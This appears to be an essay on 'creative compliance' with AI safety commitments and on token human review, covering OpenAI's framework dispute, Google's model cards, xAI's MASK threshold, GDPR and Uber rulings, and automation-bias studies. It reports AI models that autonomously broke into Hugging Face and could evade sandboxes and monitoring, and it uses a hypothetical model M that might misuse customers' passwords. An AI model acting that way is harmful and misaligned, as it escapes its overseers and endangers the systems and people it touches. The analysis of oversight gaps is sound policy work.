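OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time, and it conceded that the monitoring was inadequate for a formal report on safeguards. Instead, OpenAI added a note to the system card in which it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

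Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments, and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the launch. A company spokesperson replied that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

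### Testing both readings against the text

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column about risk. There OpenAI warns that a High model could increase the volume of cyberattacks and that, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. The column on safeguards contains no such condition, so an engineer who looked there for what the company requires would find an unconditional requirement. One early reader understood the framework in much the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, when nobody had a stake in this dispute, described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment".

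OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The company calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and elsewhere in the framework it tells staff to work out how a risk could come about before choosing safeguards. A model that can't act alone for long is less likely to evade its monitors. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, under which a model rated High in any tracked category needs a misalignment report. OpenAI could argue that this entry would be unnecessary if a High cybersecurity rating were enough on its own. The critics can reply that the entry extends the requirement to models rated High in other categories, such as biology, where the main table doesn't impose it.

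An appendix to the framework, though only illustrative, fits the critics' reading much better than OpenAI's. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims staff can use to show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and it suggests long-range autonomy tests as evidence. A model's inability to act alone is therefore something to establish in the safeguards report, so it is a poor reason not to produce one. OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

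The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's definition requires a model to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a severe cyberattack, with no human directing it. Topping a benchmark for long tasks doesn't show that a model can do this. But OpenAI wrote in the same system card that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

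OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous hacking capabilities, so it assumed that it did. It also couldn't reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked it. Had the company been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of when they were required.

The critics read the text more accurately, but the case does not fit creative compliance well. Unlike the account manager, who followed the wording of an order to defeat its purpose, OpenAI cited its rule's purpose to justify departing from the wording. Because OpenAI had written the rule, its account of that purpose was also a claim about its own intentions. If OpenAI thought the rule was too broad, it could have rewritten it before the launch and published its reasons, which would have left critics much less to dispute.

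### The same trigger after the Hugging Face attack

Five months later, the models that broke into Hugging Face worked without human direction for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project returned to the February argument in an interview reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). He said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". The attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But it made the February defense very hard to reuse for the newer models.

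The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Johnston thought that the models met this definition on a plain reading, but conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The flaws the models exploited may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

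That dispute covers only half of the definition. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal, and this criterion has no severity requirement. To deny that the models met it, OpenAI would have had to argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target or that the attack wasn't novel. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, the company didn't answer directly and said it was conducting a thorough review.

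eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. On September 1, six weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, Astra, met the Critical threshold. OpenAI said it had gathered more evidence and run more tests in the meantime, which is consistent with either caution or reluctance.

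OpenAI's pledge to halt development ends once the company has "specified" the safeguards. By itself, that wording would let development restart once a standard was written, even if nobody had built the safeguards. Another passage of the framework closes this gap by requiring sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model, but an engineer who read only the table could miss that requirement.

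The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold know what will follow if it has. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" under that policy to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. According to Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable calls.

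### Which of OpenAI's two frameworks applies

In February, Nolan described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53. OpenAI later published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the document that SB 53 requires. By July, Nolan was calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

The safeguards at issue in February don't appear in the new document. In it, OpenAI promises to fit its safety measures to each model "as appropriate" but doesn't list which measures go with which tier. OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to the older one for how launches are approved and by whom. A regulator could therefore argue that the new document, which is binding, incorporates parts of the older one. That argument seems weak for a safeguard that the new document never mentions.

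When the Midas Project complained in September that three models had come out without risk tiers, OpenAI did not explain in its reply why the tiers were missing. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. OpenAI had described the relationship between the two frameworks in almost the same way in May.

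OpenAI promised less than the accusation suggests. Forlini and Nolan reported that the company had promised to assign each new model a tier in all four risk categories, with different safeguards for each tier. But OpenAI defines no tiers for manipulation, and it wrote that staff "review the risk tiers" when they decide whether to accept a risk. It promised to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but not the tiers themselves. Staff may have assigned tiers and left them out of the system cards.

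That would be a weak defense under SB 53's transparency rules, because a tier is the most obvious risk assessment result to publish. If staff never assigned any tiers, OpenAI would have to rely on its "where appropriate and practicable" qualifier.

For cyberattacks, the qualifier wouldn't help. The definition of Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Adding "Tier 3" would have required no further testing, but OpenAI had nothing to gain by leaving it out, since it had already disclosed the danger. The missing tier in this category looks like a simple omission, and staff may have just reused the format of earlier system cards.

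Loss of control is different because nobody can work out a model's tier from its ratings under the older Preparedness Framework. The tiers depend on how well a model works alone, deceives people and evades monitoring. The older framework sets High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement, which is part of loss of control, but treats long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research topics without levels. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which is a defensible reason not to use them yet. After the Hugging Face attack, it also had a motive to avoid publishing a model's tier. Staff were complying creatively if they left out the tier to avoid bad publicity and planned to blame the unfinished definitions. If they thought the tiers weren't ready, leaving it out was a reasonable judgment that they should have explained.

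Anthropic also has two documents. Gallagher points out that just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher considers the binding document much thinner, with tiers that carry no binding safeguards. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, but a company that put its most ambitious aims in a binding text could face a lawsuit whenever it missed one. Choosing whichever of the two documents requires less at each launch could be creative compliance, but openly publishing a modest framework is not.

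### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 with the word "experimental" in its name. The company had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on significant new public models, but it released this one without a model card, the document in which it usually reports its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had tested the model for safety and intended to publish a card when it became generally available.

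Google was still changing the model, so "experimental" was a fair description, but within days of the launch anyone with a free Gemini account could use it. If a model card is meant to tell people about a model's risks when they can start using it, these users needed one despite the label. Google's promise was voluntary, so it is doubtful that the case meets the first condition for creative compliance.

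Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and two months before it declared the model generally available. A company using the label to avoid publishing would presumably have waited until June. But journalists had started asking about the missing card before Google published it, so Google may have been responding to them.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied to it. The spokesperson later added that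 Google had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model, which is plausible but unproven. Either way, a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance. Google's better answer is its claim that it ran the evaluations it had promised.

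Under SB 53, labeling a model "experimental" or "preview" doesn't by itself change whether it counts as deployed. The statute treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the developer gives them access mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exception is sensible, since outside testers need access before a launch. But it also lets the account manager argue that his largest customer is an evaluator, which is a better argument than calling the release a preview. An investigator could test that claim by asking what the customer did with M. If it sent back two pages of comments and used M to process 40,000 invoices, evaluation probably wasn't the main purpose.

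### Use inside the company before launch

A condition that applies at release doesn't cover a model that staff are already using. In July OpenAI described one such model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. While a limited group used it under monitoring inside the company, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its usual pre-release tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. If staff had looked for problems only when a launch was near, they would have found these later.

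OpenAI's two frameworks treat internal use differently. The Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of what models can do. The binding Frontier Governance Framework covers released models. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A team that wants to delay a review therefore has an incentive to describe its work as research. The safeguards disputed in February had a similar loophole. They applied only to "large-scale" internal deployment, and the framework doesn't say how many users or machines that means.

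For Astra, OpenAI chose a condition that is harder to avoid. In August it announced that it was monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation, for risky actions and misalignment. Staff can't avoid that condition by arguing that the model hasn't launched or that only a few people are using it. They could still argue about what counts as an agent, but that gives them much less room to avoid monitoring.

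### The scope of Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic imposed the pause on itself and can end it at any time, and nobody has accused the company of evading it. But Anthropic's staff have to apply the pause, and an order worded this way would leave them several decisions to make.

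A pause on "general release" still permits limited release, so Anthropic could give a new model to fifty vetted companies during the pause. Whether that would defeat the pause depends on why the company imposed it. The filters exist to stop customers from misusing a model, so giving access to a few customers whom Anthropic has checked might be consistent with the pause's purpose as well as its wording. If Anthropic gave access to five thousand companies and checked them only through a website form, the release would effectively be general, even if Anthropic still called it limited.

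Staff would also have to decide what makes a model "new". A small update to a model already on sale probably doesn't count, but Google's Deep Think shows how much an update can change a model. Someone who wanted to ship a much stronger model could present it as a new mode of an old one. It would better serve the directive's purpose to ask whether the change would let a customer do something harmful that the current filters wouldn't catch.

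The conditions for ending the pause are the least certain part. Almost any change that blocks one more dangerous request counts as an improvement to the filters, so a team under pressure could lift the pause after a week. Anthropic could prevent this by setting a test in advance and having someone outside the launch team judge the result. For example, the test could require that outside experts fail to get past the filters in a set number of hours.

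The pause on general release doesn't stop Anthropic's own staff from using new models, and its purpose doesn't require it to. Amodei addressed part of this internal use separately. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable. Here too, staff would need to know when the 14 days begin, since a model goes through many versions before anyone calls it finished. They would also have to classify work that serves two purposes. For example, an engineer who uses the new model on day three to fix the company's training software is doing maintenance, but the fix will probably also improve the next model.

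### What outsiders can tell about intent

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published statements and often see whether people learned less or got less protection than the company seemed to promise. They can also ask what the company stood to gain, as with OpenAI's missing tiers.

The timing of OpenAI's note about the ambiguous wording does not establish that the note was an excuse. The note appeared in the system card for the model that the wording affected, which looks convenient, but the company might have discovered the problem only when it first had to apply the rule, since no earlier model had been High in cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group's records could help show which explanation is right, because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to document the reports that the group receives and the reasons for its decisions. The note was an excuse if those records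 show that somebody asked for the safeguards in January and somebody else then proposed calling the text ambiguous.

A pattern across many launches would be better evidence than any single case, but it is hard to establish. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to coding models, and later released another model that scored 49%. The 49% score proves nothing by itself, because some honest results will fall just under any limit, but ten models in a row between 47% and 50% would be suspicious. We can't tell from Gallagher's collection how common such behavior is, because the Midas Project looks for violations and has less reason to record launches where a company was stricter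 than it had to be.

Companies also make choices that don't fit a plan to evade. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it was, and volunteered that its monitoring fell short. Without those two disclosures, the Midas Project would have had far less to complain about. The system card's writers may have been candid while the people who decided to launch wanted the narrow reading, or everyone involved may have believed that reading was correct. The kind of pressure Karnofsky described can lead people to sincere conclusions that suit them, and then even their private messages would show no intention to evade.

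The account manager's preview would be just as hard to judge from the published record. His customer has the new M, the contract calls it a preview, and the company can truthfully say it previews many products. An investigator would learn more from an email he sent the week before, asking whether they could skip the safeguards if they didn't call it a release.

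## Human review that exists only on paper

The new M goes on sale with its safeguards in place, and the head of safety adds one more order: "A person must review every request M makes to use a password before it goes through." The account manager assigns this to a junior colleague. M makes about 400 requests a day, and each appears on the colleague's screen beside a green button marked "approve". He approves every request, usually within two seconds, and the log records each one as reviewed by a person.

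That satisfies the wording if "review" means only that a request went to someone who could have refused it. But the head of safety wanted someone to notice when M was about to misuse a password, and M now gets every password it requests. Governments often require similar reviews of automated decisions about loans, benefits and jobs, so most of the evidence on review in name only comes from those fields.

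### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to overrule a system and must be able to use it without being punished. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy regulator. The advisers' handbook also warned them that the system recorded every change. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organizations from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, reports that advisers rarely made changes because they feared punishment.

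Reviewers also need time. The junior colleague has 72 seconds for each of M's 400 requests in an eight-hour day without breaks, which is too little to phone a customer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported, and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, employees were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many sent them out without proper review.

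A reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion has little to check it against. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late. An assessor might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment, but only with access to the calendar. Similarly, to know whether M had permission to use a password, the junior colleague would need to see the customer's instructions and be competent enough to understand them.

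Finally, somebody has to record how often reviewers disagree with the system, and why. The Dutch regulator tells organizations to ask this about their own assessors. The record should cover approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals are recorded and a manager might question them, as in the Polish job centers, reviewers are safer approving everything.

### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

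European courts have already had to decide when a human reviewer counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", it also seems easy to get around the article by paying someone to click "approve".

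In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Spanish regulator repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

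The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software only raised the suspicion, and that two members of its risk team then examined other facts and made the final decision. The court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* puts it. It therefore treated three of the four decisions as solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver first, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

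Uber lost because it could not explain what the staff in Kraków had contributed, though the court did not establish that they approved everything. Putting the burden of proof on Uber is sensible, since it has records that the drivers lack. But the interview is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could phone every driver for three minutes, read out the accusation and close the account as planned.

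The ruling also gave companies another reason to put a person in the process. The drivers had asked how Uber's algorithms worked, but the court decided that the GDPR guarantees this information only for solely automated decisions. The driver who had been interviewed therefore got no explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the case, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. Metikoš prefers the broader reading adopted by Austria's data protection authority, which has granted a request for this kind of information when the decision was not fully automated.

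Later that year the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a different way of using a human to avoid Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the factors in her score. It argued that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

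The CJEU replied that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the score. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the score already affected the applicant significantly. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the CJEU reasoned, there would be a risk of circumvention. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

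The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person who nearly always follows it. But the judges relied on the score's "determining role" without saying how often a bank must overrule scores before they lose that role. A bank that overruled 2% of low scores would still seem to depend on them, whereas at 30% its staff would probably be deciding for themselves.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions at issue, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, so the case was not about token review. Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966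 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the fine stands, other companies will see even a reviewer who clicks "approve" all day as a cheap way to avoid a similar penalty, unless regulators check what that reviewer does.

### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The EU AI Act says more about the reviewer than the GDPR does. Besides the stop function, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

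- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output

The EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

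A company that gives its reviewers no way to refuse would clearly break these rules. The rules are less clear about a reviewer who has a "reject" button but no time to use it. Neither the article on design nor the one on choosing overseers sets a minimum time per case or requires a count of disagreements. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. Article 14 also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a review process that was never likely to do either would be hard to defend.

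The requirement to "remain aware of automation bias" is probably the easiest to meet on paper. A company can show its staff a slide about the bias every year, but knowing about it may not make them better at catching errors.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Radiologists train for years to make the same judgments they are supposed to check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced went from about 80% to 20%.

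In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The half who got sound advice averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73%. They probably caught many of the errors, since following all of them should have lowered their scores more, but the training did not fully protect them.

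People who review job applications with an AI's help may adopt its bias instead of correcting it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates with and without help from a simulated AI. Participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or one with no racial preference. When the AI favored one group, participants also favored that group, in up to 90% of cases.

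A larger experiment suggests that some reviewers put their employer's wishes first. The European Commission's research center tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Making it easier to reject a recommendation won't do much if reviewers think their employer wants them to approve it.

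These experiments used short tasks with no real patient or applicant at stake, so real reviewers may be more careful. They may also be more tired, since M's reviewer judges 400 nearly identical requests a day for months, which no participant had to do.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Some scholars see results like these as a reason to stop treating a human reviewer as the main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. He argued that they rest on the largely untested assumption that people can do the oversight required. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people can't do it reliably.

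Second, he argues that a requirement that doesn't work can be worse than none. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions get "meaningful human review". If the reviewer can't catch errors, the agency can still use a faulty system, the public has a false sense of security, and the blame for mistakes falls on a junior official instead of on the agency or the vendor.

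Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or to let them decide alone.

One reply is that reviewers have mostly failed because their organizations made it hard for them to succeed. The Polish advisers had too much work and managers who discouraged overrides, so their record is weak evidence of what well-supported advisers could do. EDPS takes roughly this position, treating human oversight as one safeguard among several and listing ways to improve it. The radiologists' experience weakens this reply, because they had expertise and still followed bad suggestions. Green would let an agency rely on reviewers if it could show that they work,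 so the two sides mainly disagree about who has to produce the evidence.

Another reply is that a mediocre reviewer still catches some mistakes. In an example from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, an algorithm flags a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, and a person quickly sees that it's a typo. Whether that justifies the policy depends on what would happen without it. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, the reviewer helps. If the algorithm was approved because review was promised, everyone affected by an error the reviewer misses may be worse off. Similarly, the head of safety might never have let M near customers' passwords without a reviewer, in which case the junior colleague's clicking has made customers less safe.

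Green's alternative could also become a formality. An agency could submit a 200-page justification that nobody reads, much like the cosmetic compliance programs Krawiec described. But unlike the junior colleague's clicks, the justification would be public, so people outside the company, such as a journalist or a rival vendor, could check it.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In New York City, an employer can use a human reviewer to argue that a law on hiring software doesn't apply. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human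 ones. An employer whose recruiter glances at each ranking can claim that the recruiter's judgment counts for more than the ranking.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice for applicants. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that outsiders can't tell why one has posted no audit. It may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" and did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law.

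Employers that do publish an audit can also leave out certain historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

The city's enforcement didn't establish which companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's helpline staff correctly routed three of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law.

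Applicants often don't know when software has screened them, so a low number of complaints isn't reassuring. The Comptroller found that the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a press release that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An employer that discloses nothing therefore attracts less scrutiny than one that publishes a flawed audit.

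The agency's reviewers may not have known what to look for, since the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included staff training and written procedures. Nobody has shown that the agency's staff were trying to protect employers.

### Gaming the duty or lacking the time

M's reviewer might be clicking through requests for either of two reasons. He may agree with the account manager that M is harmless and approve everything so that customers' jobs finish sooner, even though he knows what the order is for, which is creative compliance. Or he may still have his old job to do, and he reads the first fifty requests carefully each morning and clicks through the rest because the queue has to be empty by six.

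In the second case, he knows he is probably missing some misused passwords, but he doesn't have time to do the job properly. If he tells the account manager so, he has done most of what anyone could fairly ask of him, though he should also stop marking unread requests as reviewed. The account manager is then the one complying creatively, because he or she knows that one person can't check 400 requests a day and does nothing about it. Management played a similar part in Robodebt by setting targets that discouraged proper checks, though that alone doesn't prove anyone meant to defeat the purpose of the review.

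The approval rate won't show which explanation is right. If one request in 200 is improper, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them, compared with 100% for someone who never looks. The head of safety would learn more by slipping in twenty fake requests that are plainly unauthorized, then halving the junior colleague's workload and slipping in twenty more. If the colleague had been short of time, he should catch more of the second batch. If he catches none in either batch, he may be approving requests only to satisfy the rule, or he may trust M too much or not understand what he is looking at. Someone would have to ask him about a few of the fakes to find out which.

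The remedies differ too. The head of safety could approve M's routine requests automatically and send a person only the twenty or so a day that fall outside a customer's usual pattern. That would give an overloaded reviewer more than twenty minutes for each, but it wouldn't help with a reviewer who was gaming the duty and would finish all of them in under a minute.

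## Detailed rules

The order to review M's password requests failed because two seconds and a click could count as a "review". The head of safety could spell out what a reviewer has to do, then rewrite the original shutdown order the same way, naming every machine and every copy of M. Most people add detail like this when somebody dodges an instruction, and it often helps, though it never covers everything.

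### Why every rule has gaps

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer describes a restaurant that puts up a "No dogs" sign after a dog annoys the customers. The owner wants to prevent annoyance, but a dog is easier to recognize at the door. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose doesn't, because it keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table. It is also under-inclusive, because it doesn't keep out a man who shouts into his phone all through dinner. Schauer thought every rule had this problem, because rules generalize, and the fact that triggers a rule usually, but not always, accompanies what the drafter cares about.

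Creative compliers exploit under-inclusive rules, as the account manager did when he moved his job to a cluster that nobody calls production. Over-inclusive rules help them less directly. If a shutdown order covers the hospital pharmacy, a conscientious engineer has reason to resent it, and the head of safety is under pressure to add an exception that other people can then try to fit.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different weakness in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a park bans vehicles, the ban plainly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a word "open texture". The order's wording misses the research cluster, while nobody can be sure whether "model M" includes M Support, the fine-tuned version that handles billing questions. The head of safety can add words to deal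 with either problem, but the new words will have uncertain edges too.

Hart also explained why drafters can't solve this problem with better wording. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want to happen in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that never thought about toy cars has yet to choose between children's fun and a quiet park. Similarly, the head of safety didn't know that a hospital had come to depend on M, and so had no intention about the hospital that better wording could have expressed.

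### How added detail creates new edges

Suppose the head of safety replaces "in production" with "on the production servers, the research cluster and the programmers' machines". The account manager can no longer exploit the vagueness of "in production". But people tend to read a list as complete, and lawyers commonly argue, under the name *expressio unius*, that whoever names some things means to leave out the rest. The cloud company's copy of M, which many readers would have counted as production, now looks exempt because it isn't on the list.

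Exact limits also let people see how far they can go. An engineer who isn't sure whether a short test run would break the order might not risk it. If the order permits runs of "under ten minutes", she can run M for nine minutes at a time all night. A phrase meant to add precision can also be unclear, like the cost figure in SB 1047's definition of a derivative.

But a rule can have more edges and still leave less room for evasion, so a drafter who closes one large gap and opens four tiny ones has probably made progress. After the rewrite, the account manager has fewer places to run his job, and most of them are less convenient.

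### What a rule costs and what a principle costs

Detail also takes time to write, and Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, asked in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when it is worth that time. He uses "standard" for roughly what others call a principle, and distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones those are. Either type can be simple or complicated.

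A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to study the substances in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because every company has to work out for itself what it may release, and a court has to do that work again in each dispute. So the more often people will use a command, the stronger the case for a rule. They break even at this number of uses:

(cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the principle) ÷ (cost of applying the principle once − cost of applying the rule once)

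M's password requests can serve as an example, with invented figures. The head of safety could write the principle "M may use a password only when the customer would want it to." Writing it takes an hour, including a conversation with a lawyer, but a reviewer then needs about ten minutes per request to work out what the customer would want. Or the head of safety could write the rule "M may use a password only if the customer's written instructions name the account." Writing it takes 100 hours, because staff have to go through months of old jobs and decide how to handle shared accounts and expired permissions, but a reviewer can then check each request in a minute.

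| | Writing | Each request | Total for 100 requests | Total for 660 requests | Total for 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | 100 hours | 1 minute | 102 hours | 111 hours | 167 hours |
| Principle | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 18 hours | 111 hours | 668 hours |

The rule takes 99 more hours to write and saves nine minutes per request, so it makes up the extra time after 660 requests. M makes 400 a day, so this happens before the end of the second day. Shutdown orders are much rarer. If a shutdown rule also took 99 extra hours to write and saved nine hours each time, the company would have to shut down 11 models to make up the time. At three shutdowns a year, that would take almost four years, and by then the company's systems would have changed so much that someone would have to rewrite the rule.

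Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a command requires if they can easily find out what that is. A reviewer who has 72 seconds per request can apply the rule about named accounts but would have to guess what the principle requires.

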